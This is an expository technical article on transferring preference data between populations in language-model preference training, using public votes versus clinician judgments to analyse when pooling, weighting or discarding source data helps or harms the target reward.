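# When training on a related preference distribution helps or harms the target objective

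## The setting: one population trains the policy, another judges it

Most language models go through a stage of preference training. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer uses many thousands of these choices to shift the model toward the kind of response they picked. These people are mostly those a developer can hire or reach, such as contract workers, students and users of a free app. The model may then be used by others, such as a hospital, a law firm or speakers of another language. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this kind of training, lists as an open question whether preferences gathered from paid workers transfer to the people who end up using the model.

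Medicine shows how much scarcer expert preferences can be than public ones. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where licensed clinicians ask two randomly chosen models their own questions and pick the response they prefer. In about eight months, up to 1 November 2025, it collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians. LMArena, a similar public site, does not check who its users are. Its latest public release holds about 136,000 votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). That is about 87 LMArena votes for every clinician preference, collected in less than half the time.

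A developer building an assistant for clinicians would be tempted to train it on the public's votes. The public would then be the source population, whose preferences are used to train the model, and the clinicians would be the target population, whose preferences determine whether the model is good.

### From comparisons to a policy

A comparison records only which of two responses won. To turn wins into a quantity that training can maximise, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), its reward, and sets the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

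P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response with a one-point lead has a 73% chance, and one with a two-point lead has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

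A reward model is a network that estimates r. As Lambert describes, developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response, then training the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible under those numbers. The source reward is the r that would reproduce the source population's choices, and the target reward does the same for the target population.

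Such an r need not exist. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that real choices may not have the structure Bradley–Terry assumes. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. According to a result cited in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), a single reward fitted to people with different tastes converges, even with unlimited data, to a Borda-rule aggregate, which roughly ranks each response by how often it beats the alternatives. "The population's reward" is therefore shorthand for a particular kind of average, and two populations can differ in their averages just because they contain the same kinds of people in different proportions.

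The next step trains the policy, meaning the model that will write the responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective. Find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution over responses lies from the old one, and the regularisation strength β sets how much each unit of distance costs. The problem has an exact solution:

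π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and one has a reward one point higher, then at β = 1 the trained policy produces the better one 73% of the time, which is how often the population prefers it. At β = 0.1 the trained policy favors the better one by about 22,000 to one, so a 73% majority becomes near-certainty. A one-point error in the reward would change the odds by the same factor.

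Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this formula to express a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant for the prompt that cancels when two responses are compared. The developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model.

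*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) describes two populations that share the same prompts and reference policy but have different rewards. The source population supplies many comparisons and the target population supplies few. In the paper's example, the source is student doctors and the target is an experienced doctor. With unlimited source data and a perfect fit, training produces the policy that is best by the source reward. The developer can't learn from the source data alone how far this policy is from the one that is best by the target reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a developer keeps optimizing a proxy reward until the true objective gets worse.

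### How two sets of preferences differ

The first possibility is that clinicians and the public would judge any given pair of responses alike but see different pairs, which statisticians call covariate shift. The medical case certainly involves some of it. About a third of the questions on MedArena concern treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth of the conversations run over several turns, while the general public rarely uses chatbots this way. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (Cai and Wei, 2019) defines covariate shift formally. X is the item to judge, here a prompt with two responses, and Y is the verdict. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X differs between the populations, but the probability of each verdict given X does not.

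Posterior drift is the opposite case, where the two populations judge the same items differently. Shown the same two answers about a morning headache, the public might mostly pick the reassuring one and clinicians the one that orders a test. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) calls this form of difference particularly challenging. The difficulty is that some source labels are wrong for the target population, and collecting more of them only makes the model more confident in the error. Under pure covariate shift, every source label is still valid for the target population, though the labeled item may be of little use.

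Populations also differ in how carefully they judge. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents this with a multiplier on the reward difference inside the Bradley–Terry formula. An annotator with a multiplier of 1 follows the formula, and one with a multiplier of 0 chooses at random. Comparisons alone cannot reveal the multiplier because, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) shows for a similar model, the likelihood of the data depends only on the multiplier times the reward difference. Careless people with strong preferences therefore look the same as careful people with mild ones. This kind of noise is fairly harmless to the policy. Halving every reward difference has exactly the same effect as doubling β, so the policy still moves in the right direction but stays closer to the reference, which can be corrected by lowering β.

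Uneven noise is worse than uniform noise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. When their attention lapses, they fall back on a default, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats, and the fitted reward can then reverse the ranking that careful judgment would give. A consistent default fits the Bradley–Terry model well, so a good fit to the source data is not evidence that the reward is correct.

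Noise is technically a form of posterior drift, since it changes how often one response wins, and Cai and Wei treat it that way. Their first example is crowdsourcing, with many noisy labels from the public and a few accurate ones from experts. They assume that both groups have the same majority answer on every item, arguing that a worker should do no worse than a coin toss. This assumption is important because it makes every source label evidence for the right answer, however weak. It is plausible for labelling photographs, but much less so where experts and lay people want different things from an answer.

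The public dataset MultiPref can show how often the majority preferences of two populations differ without covariate shift, because both populations judged the same pairs. Two crowdworkers and two experts, people with graduate degrees in the relevant field, judged each of its 10,461 pairs, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so a plain comparison of crowd and expert labels would pick up a lot of noise. Jha's main analysis kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs, and their labels differed on 23.6% when "tie" was counted as a separate label.

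Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because the filter keeps the easier pairs, but that seems too strong, since two people can agree by chance. Suppose two pools had identical tastes, and every annotator independently picked the better-liked response 68% of the time, the other one 16% of the time, and a tie otherwise. Two experts would then disagree on 49% of pairs. Both pools would be unanimous on 26% of pairs, close to the 27.6% in the data, and within that subset they would name opposite winners 9% of the time despite having the same tastes. Their labels would differ on about 18% of the subset, somewhat below the observed 23.6%, so there may also be a real difference in taste, but two votes per pool are too few to say how large it is.

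Most comparisons between datasets do not use the same prompts and responses. In Anthropic's Helpful dataset, prompts average 162 tokens (word fragments) and preferred responses average 56. In HelpSteer3, another public preference dataset, the averages are 565 and 389. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the responses come from different sources and that the annotators worked under different policies. Any of these differences may explain why a reward model trained on one such dataset does badly on another, and the score on the second dataset is not enough to identify which.

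### Negative transfer and its baseline

In machine learning, negative transfer means that adding source data makes predictions on the target worse. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the study of the problem to a 2005 experiment that closely resembles the medical case, since it used one person's decisions to predict another's. In that experiment, reported in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues, 2005), 21 people, eight from a military exercise and 13 from universities, supplied 3,966 decisions on whether to accept a meeting invitation. The researchers predicted one person's decisions from between 2 and 32 of that person's own examples, with or without another person's examples added. Adding examples from a similar person improved the predictions, but adding examples from a dissimilar person made them worse than adding none.

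Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the idea into a measurement. Write A(S, T) for what algorithm A produces from source data S and target data T, and A(∅, T) for what it produces from the target data alone. The negative transfer gap is

target error of A(S, T) − target error of A(∅, T).

A positive gap means that the source data did harm. Wang and colleagues argue that both sides of the comparison must use the same algorithm. If each side used the best possible algorithm, negative transfer could never occur, because an algorithm given source data can always ignore them. If a particular algorithm were compared with the best possible target-only one, a mediocre algorithm would count as a case of negative transfer even if it ignored the source data. In preference training, both sides should also use the same β, or at least the same procedure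 for choosing it, since otherwise the gap partly measures how strongly each policy was optimized.

Even with the algorithm fixed, "did the source data help?" can have several answers. Take some invented scores, out of 100, that a target population might give four policies:

| Training | Score from the target population |
|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50 |
| Source data only | 58 |
| Target data only | 62 |
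| Both together | 65 |

Training on the source population alone is 8 points better than no training and 4 points worse than training on the target population alone. Adding the source data to the target data still improves the result by 3 points.

For a developer who has no target data, the negative transfer gap compares 58 with 50, because without the source data that developer is left with the reference policy. For a developer who already has the target data, the gap compares 65 with 62. Neither comparison shows negative transfer. Comparing 58 with 62 shows which dataset to use if a developer can have only one, but that result is no reason to discard the source data.

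The opposite mistake is also possible. If training on both together had scored 60, the policy would have beaten the reference by 10 points but scored 2 points lower than a policy trained on the target data alone. An experimenter who never ran the target-only baseline would have reported a success.

Whether source data helps or harms also depends on the amount of target data. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on product photographs from Amazon and tested it on photographs from a digital SLR camera. They distorted each source image with probability 0.3 and independently gave it a random label with probability 0.3. They then varied how many of the target training images had labels.

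| Target training images with labels | Accuracy with source data | Accuracy without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.9 | 3.6 | −37.3 |
| 10% | 54.8 | 50.4 | −4.4 |
| 30% | 73.3 | 79.8 | +6.5 |
| 50% | 77.6 | 89.7 | +12.1 |

Every row of the table uses the same source data. The source helps a lot at the top, where there are no target labels and the baseline is guessing among 31 categories, which almost any classifier would improve on. As target labels are added, accuracy improves in both columns, but faster without the source, because the source's errors limit the other classifier. By the bottom of the table, using the source clearly lowers accuracy.

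Rosenstein and colleagues saw what looks like the reverse, with the harm from dissimilar people fading as the target person's own examples increased. The algorithms explain the difference. Rosenstein's 2005 method could learn from the data how similar two people were and loosen the tie between them accordingly. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of their classifier that gives less weight to source examples unlike the target data. Its gaps for the same four rows were −37.4, −9.8, −2.8 and −1.7, so the benefit shrank toward zero but did not turn into harm. More target data make negative transfer more likely for a method that counts every source example in full, but they give a method that can discount the source more evidence for doing so.

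The same experiments give some support to the view that posterior drift is the more dangerous difference. When Wang and colleagues distorted the images but left every label correct, which is covariate shift alone, none of the three methods they tried showed negative transfer, even with every source image distorted and 30% of the target training images labelled. The result is encouraging but may not generalize, because they ran that test on two image collections already known to be very similar.

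All of this requires labels from the target population, and Zhang and colleagues note that no one can compute the gap without them. The target sample is small, and each of its 1,571 clinician preferences used for training leaves one fewer for testing whether the public's votes helped.

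## Pooling two populations' comparisons: less noise, more bias

The simplest way to use a few clinician preferences and many public ones is to pool them in one dataset and fit one reward. The extra data reduces sampling noise but also pulls the fitted reward toward what the public prefers. For a single pair of responses, we can work out which effect is larger with simple algebra.

### One reward difference

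Suppose both populations vote many times on the same two responses, A and B. If a member of the target population prefers A with probability p, then under Bradley–Terry that population's reward difference r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Let the source population's reward difference be larger by δ.

The developer estimates p as the share of n votes that A wins, an estimate with variance p(1 − p)/n. Converting this share to log-odds multiplies small errors by 1/(p(1 − p)), so the estimated reward difference has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). Near even odds, this is 4/n. With 100 votes, the typical error is 0.2, which is the difference in log-odds between a 50% and a 55% preference. At p = 0.9, the variance is about 11/n, so the pair needs nearly three times as many votes for the same precision.

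Now combine the two populations' estimates, with weight α on the target's and 1 − α on the source's. The expected squared error is

E(α) = α² · 4/n_T + (1 − α)² · (4/n_S + δ²),

where n_T and n_S are the numbers of target and source votes. Using the target votes alone means α = 1 and an error of 4/n_T. Naive pooling counts every vote equally, so α = n_T/(n_T + n_S) and the error becomes

4/(n_T + n_S) + (n_S/(n_T + n_S))² · δ².

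Comparing the two errors shows that pooling is worse than target-only whenever

δ² > 4(1/n_S + 1/n_T).

With 10,000 source votes, if 50% of the target population and 60% of the source population prefer A (δ = 0.4), pooling does harm once there are more than about 25 target votes. If 52.5% of the source population prefer A instead (δ = 0.1), the threshold rises to about 417 target votes. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) of each approach. The "best weight" columns use the α that minimises E(α).

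| Target votes | Target only | Pooled, δ = 0.4 | Best weight, δ = 0.4 | Pooled, δ = 0.1 | Best weight, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.400 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.397 | 0.179 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.364 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.054 |

The pooled error stays close to δ because the source votes far outnumber the target votes. A larger source sample makes this worse, because pooling weights every vote equally and so gives a larger source more influence. At δ = 0.1, pooling with 400 source votes never does harm, however many target votes there are. With 500 source votes, the harm starts beyond 2,000 target votes, and with 10,000 it starts beyond 417.

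### The best weight, and the cost of not knowing δ

Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, studied this problem for Google, which had a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers and a possibly much larger panel of volunteers. In the notation used here, their best weight on the target estimate is

α = (δ² + 4/n_S) / (δ² + 4/n_S + 4/n_T).

At this weight the squared error is exactly α times the target-only error. Since α is below one, a developer who knew the size of δ would never lose by using the source. (A developer who also knew its sign could simply subtract it.)

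Chen and colleagues measure the gain in extra target observations, and here it is at most 4/δ², even with unlimited source data. That is 25 votes at δ = 0.4 and 400 at δ = 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on how many target votes the developer already has, so the source data helps a great deal with 50 target votes and hardly at all with 50,000.

The developer has to estimate δ, and the obvious estimate is the difference between the two populations' estimated log-odds. The variance of this estimate, 4/n_S + 4/n_T, equals the threshold for δ² above, so pooling starts to do harm when the true δ reaches one standard error. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect a difference of that size only 17% of the time. At two standard errors, pooling with a very large source has about four times the squared error of using the target data alone, and the test still misses the difference nearly half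 the time. This helps explain why testing for a difference and pooling if none appears had the highest worst-case error of the data-driven methods in a simulation by Chen and colleagues.

Gentler methods shrink the source's weight gradually as the observed difference grows. A classical result, cited in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022), limits all of them. For a single quantity, no combination beats the target-only estimate at every possible bias, so any method that gains when δ is small must lose at some larger δ. Oberst and colleagues analysed the plug-in method, which puts the estimated δ into the formula for the best weight. When the two samples are independent, its squared error is at most 2.25 times the target-only error, whatever the bias. In one simulation with equally precise estimates,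 it stopped helping at a bias of about two standard errors. For most of the methods they compared, the harm peaked between three and five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to matter but still hard to detect. At larger biases, the plug-in method does less harm because it gives the source very little weight when the difference is obvious.

The error of naive pooling, by contrast, grows without limit as δ grows. In *Introducing the b-value*, Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) suggest stating how much a conclusion depends on the unknown bias. Their b-value is the largest bias, in standard errors of the target-only estimate, up to which the combined data still give a significant result. A developer could then report that clinicians prefer A, assuming the public's bias is below a stated size, and let readers judge whether that assumption is plausible.

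### Rewards with many features

Most developers fit a reward to many pairs of responses at once, rather than collecting thousands of votes on one pair. They use features the responses share, such as length, tone and factual accuracy. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Estimating each weight adds sampling noise, and in the regression model of Chen and colleagues, the variance of the target-only estimate is proportional to d.

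Let Δ² be the squared gap between the two populations' reward differences, averaged over the pairs the target population sees. If both populations judge similar pairs, mostly near even odds, the earlier calculation carries over with d times the noise, and pooling does harm when

Δ² > 4d(1/n_S + 1/n_T).

If the 1,571 clinician preferences on MedArena and the roughly 136,000 public votes on LMArena typically disagree by Δ = 0.4, then by this formula pooling them would harm a reward with fewer than about 62 features and help one with more. The final layer of a real reward model takes thousands of inputs, but this makes the threshold easier to meet only if Δ stays fixed as features are added. Δ can grow because richer rewards can capture more of the disagreement. For example, a reward based only on length can't represent a disagreement between clinicians and the public about ordering tests, while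 a richer one can. If each new feature adds its own disagreement, both sides of the inequality grow together and the extra features don't make pooling any safer.

The classical limit on combinations also disappears when there are several features. Chen and colleagues proved that, with normally distributed noise and at least five coefficients, some weighted combinations have a lower expected error than the target-only estimate at every bias, provided the target sample leaves at least ten degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. In their simulations, the gains were large when the bias was small, but the methods differed little when it was large. The guarantee covers only the total error over all coefficients, not the error on any particular one, as Oberst and colleagues point out for the related shrinkage estimators. A pooled reward could therefore be more accurate overall but less accurate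 on the one feature that clinicians care about most.

### A bound for predictors of any kind

A linear reward is a convenient special case. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound for any class of yes-or-no predictors, which here predict which of two responses wins. The developer chooses the predictor ĥ that minimises

α · (error on the target votes) + (1 − α) · (error on the source votes),

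where error means the share of votes predicted wrongly. Then, with probability at least 1 − η,

target error of ĥ ≤ best possible target error + 4C·√(α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S) + 2(1 − α)·(½·divergence + U + λ).

The best possible target error is that of the best predictor in the class, which no amount of data can improve on.

The square root is the sampling noise, and it contains the same α²/n_T and (1 − α)²/n_S terms as the calculation for one reward difference. C measures how flexible the class is. It equals √(2d·log(2(m + 1)) + 2·log(8/η)), where m is the total number of votes and d is now the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and an intercept, d is 1,601.

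The last bracket is the penalty for using the source, and it vanishes at α = 1. Its divergence term measures how much the source and target comparisons differ, relative to this class of predictors. Any two predictors in the class disagree with each other at some rate on source pairs and at some rate on target pairs, and the divergence is twice the largest possible gap between those two rates. It depends on which prompts and responses each population sees, not on how anyone voted, so it captures covariate shift, and a developer can study it without labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source items from target items. If the classifier does no better than chance, their estimate is zero. U allows for the sampling error in the divergence and shrinks as the number of unlabelled pairs grows.

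The remaining term, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single predictor can achieve. It accounts for all the disagreement between the two populations about the same pair. Suppose both populations see identical pairs, everyone votes with their own group's majority, and the majorities conflict on 10% of pairs. The divergence is zero, but any predictor must be wrong for one group on each conflicting pair, so λ is at least 0.1 no matter how flexible the predictor class is.

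Unlabelled data and source votes aren't enough to determine λ. Clinicians might agree with every public verdict, in which case λ could be 0, or reverse every one, in which case λ must be 1. The prompts, responses and public votes would be the same in both cases, so only clinicians' votes can distinguish them. Ben-David and colleagues add that a developer with enough target labels to measure λ accurately wouldn't need the source data.

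The bound is also very pessimistic for preference votes on subjective choices, because the joint error λ counts disagreement within a population as if it were disagreement between populations. Suppose clinicians and the public have identical tastes, and each group splits 70–30 on every pair. The best predictor is wrong 30% of the time for each group, so λ is 0.6, even though pooling would be harmless.

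### When the bound favours target, source or both

Write A for the whole bracket, ½·divergence + U + λ. Dropping constants and logarithms, Ben-David and colleagues minimise

√d · √(α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S) + (1 − α)·A.

The answer depends on the ratio K = d/A². Once n_T reaches K, the best α is 1 and the bound favours ignoring the source, even an infinite one. In their worked example d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, so this happens at about 3,130 target labels. Below K the best weight is

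α = n_T/(n_T + n_S) · (1 + n_S / √(K(n_T + n_S) − n_T·n_S)).

α is 0 only when there are no target labels. If A = 0, it reduces to n_T/(n_T + n_S), which is naive pooling. Otherwise, it gives each target vote more weight than each source vote. In the paper's example, with 1,571 clinician preferences and 136,000 public votes, α is about 0.12, so each clinician preference counts as much as about 11 public votes.

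Ben-David and colleagues also describe a second threshold, below which a source sample is too small to be worth using, but their formula doesn't produce one. Whenever n_T is below K, α is below 1 for any positive number of source votes and approaches 1 smoothly as that number falls to zero.

The cut-off at K differs from the earlier result, that a source with a known δ should always get some weight, because the two calculations minimise different quantities. Squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a small weight on the source adds almost no error through bias. The bound adds the bias itself to the standard deviation, so even a small weight adds a bias term proportional to that weight. A zero weight from the bound is therefore best read as a sign that the source would bring little further benefit. When the source is large, both calculations put the turning point where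 n_T is roughly the number of parameters divided by the squared disagreement.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the advice on Amazon reviews, predicting whether a review of clothing was positive with the help of reviews of other products. The bound was too loose to estimate the error, since for books and DVDs the distance term alone exceeded one half. However, the α that minimised the bound also gave a low measured error, and the best α rose as target labels were added. They left λ out of the calculation because words of praise mean much the same across products. The experiment therefore supports the bound's treatment of covariate shift but provides little evidence about populations that disagree about the same item.

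### A bound for Bradley–Terry rewards

*Multi-Attribute Preferences* (Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi, 2024) works directly with Bradley–Terry comparisons. Its source data are comparisons of the same objects on other attributes. For example, hotel guests might compare hotels on breakfast, hygiene and price as well as overall, and the researcher wants the overall ranking. The mathematics is the same if each "attribute" is a different population.

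The method first fits one set of rewards, û, to the pooled comparisons. It then refits the rewards to the target comparisons alone, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance from û. With no penalty, the result is the target-only estimate, and it approaches the pooled estimate as the penalty grows.

For the theory, Hermes and colleagues assume that each pair of the M objects is compared with the same probability p, that all populations vote on the same pairs, and that each population contributes a fixed number of independent votes per pair. They also assume that the pooled votes follow a Bradley–Terry model, though they acknowledge that mixtures generally don't. Suppose the target population is indifferent between A, B and C, while the source population prefers A to B and B to C by two points each. In an equal mixture, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Under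 Bradley–Terry, A would then beat C 83% of the time, but the mixture gives 74%. The Bradley–Terry assumption is more reasonable when reward differences are small.

Under these assumptions, and with a large enough penalty, the largest error in any object's reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

gap + κ²·√(log M / (M·p·(n_T + n_S))),

where n_T and n_S now count votes per pair. The gap is the largest difference between the target's true rewards and those that unlimited pooled data would give. The factor κ is e raised to the range of the pooled rewards, so κ² is already about 55 when they span two points. The corresponding target-only bound has no gap, the target's own κ, and n_T in place of n_T + n_S.

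More source votes shrink the square-root term but not the gap. For the transfer bound to fall faster than the target-only bound, the gap must shrink faster than 1/√n_T. A fixed gap can still be worth accepting in a small sample, as it was for one reward difference. The theorem's bound for the corrected estimate is the bound for the pooled estimate plus a term that shrinks as the penalty grows. This shows that the correction does little harm when the penalty is large, but not that it removes any bias.

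The evidence that correction helps comes from simulations. In one set, Hermes and colleagues ranked 20 objects using a target attribute and 20 other attributes, some close to the target and some far from it. "Screened" means the method chose which attributes to include using held-out target data, and "known sources" means it was given the list of close attributes. The figures are errors in the estimated rewards, averaged over different numbers of close attributes.

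| Comparisons per attribute | Target only | All pooled | Screened and corrected | Known sources, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Tripling the data barely changed the pooled error but cut the target-only error by almost half, to below the pooled error. Correction did much better than either here. However, with 10 objects, five other attributes, looser similarity and 1,500 comparisons, target-only had an error of 0.12 and both corrected versions had 0.14.

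Hermes and colleagues also applied the method to real preferences for eba, a West African food made from cassava. Consumers in Cameroon and Nigeria compared 13 cassava varieties on overall preference and seven other attributes, with 1,200 comparisons for each. All seven passed the screening, and using them changed the ranking considerably. The variety Sape fell from first to seventh, and Game Changer rose from fifth to first. Nobody knows the true ranking, so the example doesn't show whether the source data helped. The screening rule also allows a small loss of accuracy on held-out target data, so passing it is weak evidence that an attribute is useful.

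### What no method can beat

The bounds so far each apply to a particular method. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method. It covers linear regression with normally distributed features and noise, where the source's and target's predictions differ by at most Δ. As before, Δ² is the average squared difference on the target's inputs. For any method, some source and target within that distance produce at least the error in the table. This error excludes the noise in the labels, which has variance σ². D, which must be at least 20, is roughly the number of parameters. The table assumes that features vary in the same way in both populations.

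| Distance between source and target | Worst-case error is at least |
|---|---|
| Large: Δ² ≥ 0.69·σ²D/n_T | σ²D/(256·n_T) |
| Moderate | (Δ²/100)·(1 − 0.8·n_T·Δ²/(σ²D)) |
| Small: Δ² < σ²D/(2,025·(n_S + n_T)) | Δ²/1,000 + 0.006·σ²D/(n_S + n_T) |

When the distance between source and target is small, source and target observations are interchangeable in the error bound. At moderate distances, the bound doesn't depend on the number of source observations, so even unlimited source data can't bring the error to zero. At large distances, the bound is proportional to 1/n_T, where n_T is the number of target observations, which is the same rate as with target data alone.

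The boundary of the last regime, Δ² ≈ 0.69·σ²D/n_T, is close to the point where naive pooling with a large source starts to do harm, Δ² ≈ σ²d/n_T. So once naive pooling is harmful, a cleverer method can improve on target-only by at most a constant factor in the worst case. That factor could be as large as about 256, because the bound is 256 times smaller than the target-only error of about σ²D/n_T. These results are for regression. Bradley–Terry votes near even odds behave much like regression data with σ² = 4, but the theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

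Mousavi Kalan and colleagues checked the pattern in simulations with 200 features, 30 outputs and 50 target observations. When the two tasks were close, adding source data kept lowering the error, but when they were far apart, the improvement soon stopped. In another simulation, they used 50 held-out target observations to choose how much weight to give the source data, allowing a weight of zero. The error rose roughly with the square of the distance between the tasks and levelled off once the source was too different to be useful.

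If both populations judge the same pairs, a single distance like Δ is the same whichever of them supplies the training data, which limits its use for choosing a source. A transfer exponent, which describes how quickly error on the target must shrink as error on the source shrinks, can differ between the two directions.

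## Measures of relatedness that depend on direction

Suppose a model must choose between two stock replies to people who describe a symptom, "see a doctor" and "rest at home". Each case has a severity between 0 and 1. Clinicians and the public always agree that "see a doctor" is the better reply above 0.5 and "rest at home" is better below it, so the model only has to learn the cut-off. The clinicians' cases are spread evenly across the severity range. The public asks mostly about trivial complaints and emergencies, so its cases are rarer near the cut-off, with density 4·|severity − 0.5|.

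A learned cut-off that is off by t gives the wrong reply in a fraction t of the clinicians' cases, but in only 2t² of the public's. An error of 0.1 affects 10% of the clinicians' cases and 2% of the public's, and an error of 0.01 affects 1% and 0.02%.

Among 10,000 public cases, about one will lie within 0.007 of the cut-off on a given side, so the public's votes locate the cut-off to roughly that precision. About 140 clinician cases would give the same precision. In the other direction, 10,000 clinician cases locate the cut-off to about 0.0001, and matching that would take about 50 million public cases.

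A symmetric distance cannot reflect this difference. For example, the distance term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, ½·divergence, is 0.25 here whichever population supplies the training data.

The example adapts one from *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020), which does not discuss preferences. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) has a more extreme case, in which the source examples fill a cube and the target examples lie on a flat slice through it. Source labels near the slice help to classify points on it, but labels from the slice are almost no help in classifying points in the rest of the cube. A broad public dataset and a narrow clinical one might be related in the same way. Training on the public data would help somewhat with clinical questions, but training on the clinical data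 would help little with recipes or cover letters.

### The transfer exponent

The excess error of a predictor is the share of votes it gets wrong, minus the share that the best predictor in its class gets wrong. Hanneke and Kpotufe say that a source has transfer exponent ρ to a target if, for some constant C and every predictor h in the class,

C · (source excess error of h) ≥ (target excess error of h)^ρ.

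The smallest valid ρ is the informative one. For transfer from the public to the clinicians, it is 2, because the source error is 2t² when the target error is t, so a learner must cut the source error to a quarter to halve the target error. For transfer from the clinicians to the public, it is ½.

Two populations can look very different and still have a small ρ. In another of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, target cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, source cases between 0 and 2, and the true cut-off is at ½. Half the source cases lie where the target has none. But moving the cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1 causes exactly half as much error on the source as on the target, so ρ is 1 and C is 2. Source labels are then worth about half as much as target labels. Under the α-weighted bound from the previous section, the same source would appear useless on its own, because the distance penalty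 is already 1 when α is 0.

The achievable error also depends on how noisy the votes are. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with one exponent per population, written here as ν_S and ν_T. A population has noise exponent ν if any predictor's rate of disagreement with the best one is at most a constant times its excess error to the power ν. The exponent is 1 if there is no noise, and also if every pair splits at least 70–30 and the best predictor picks every winner. Many near-even pairs push it towards 0. For predictors with VC dimension d, the best target excess error that any method can guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms,

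min{ (d/n_S)^(1/((2 − ν_S)·ρ)), (d/n_T)^(1/(2 − ν_T)) }.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a limit on how well any method can perform in the worst case when ρ is at least 1, and they give a method that reaches this limit.

Without noise, the two terms are (d/n_S)^(1/ρ) and d/n_T. Setting them equal gives the effective sample size of the source data: n_S source labels are equivalent to about d·(n_S/d)^(1/ρ) target labels. A single cut-off has d = 1, so at ρ = 2, 10,000 source labels are equivalent to 100 target labels. The 140 in the medical example differs only by a constant factor. With d = 1,601, the size of the linear classifier in the previous section, the same 10,000 labels would be equivalent to about 4,000. The exponent reduces only the number of labels per parameter, n_S/d, which is already small for a large model.

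When ρ is below 1, a source label can be more useful than a target label, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. This happens when source cases cluster around the decision boundary, as the clinicians' cases do compared with the public's, or when source labels are less noisy, as when laboratory data are used to interpret field data. A developer whose target is the general public might therefore do better with a small set of difficult, carefully judged comparisons than with many more of the public's votes, provided the two groups agree on the winners.

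### Ignoring one dataset, or pooling both

The best achievable error is the smaller of two terms, each involving only one dataset. Someone who knew ρ could therefore discard the less informative dataset and increase the error by at most a constant factor. If the source labels are as informative as 100 target labels and the developer also has 100 target labels, using both is like having 200, which at best halves the error. This limits the benefit of combining the datasets, but a developer paying clinicians for labels would still care about a factor of two.

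It is hard to tell which dataset to discard. A comparison on held-out target votes is accurate only to about 1/√n_T, which may be much larger than the error achievable with a large source dataset. Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure, however, attains the best rate even when ρ is unknown.

Pooling all the data is riskier, even when both populations have the same best predictor. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) constructs two such populations for which a pooled fit has an expected target excess error of at least ¼. The pooled fit still works well for the source, and a fit to the target data alone works well for the target. At a noise exponent of 0, the paper's condition on the target and source sample sizes is n_T² ≤ n_S/8, which covers target samples of up to about 130 when there are 136,000 source votes.

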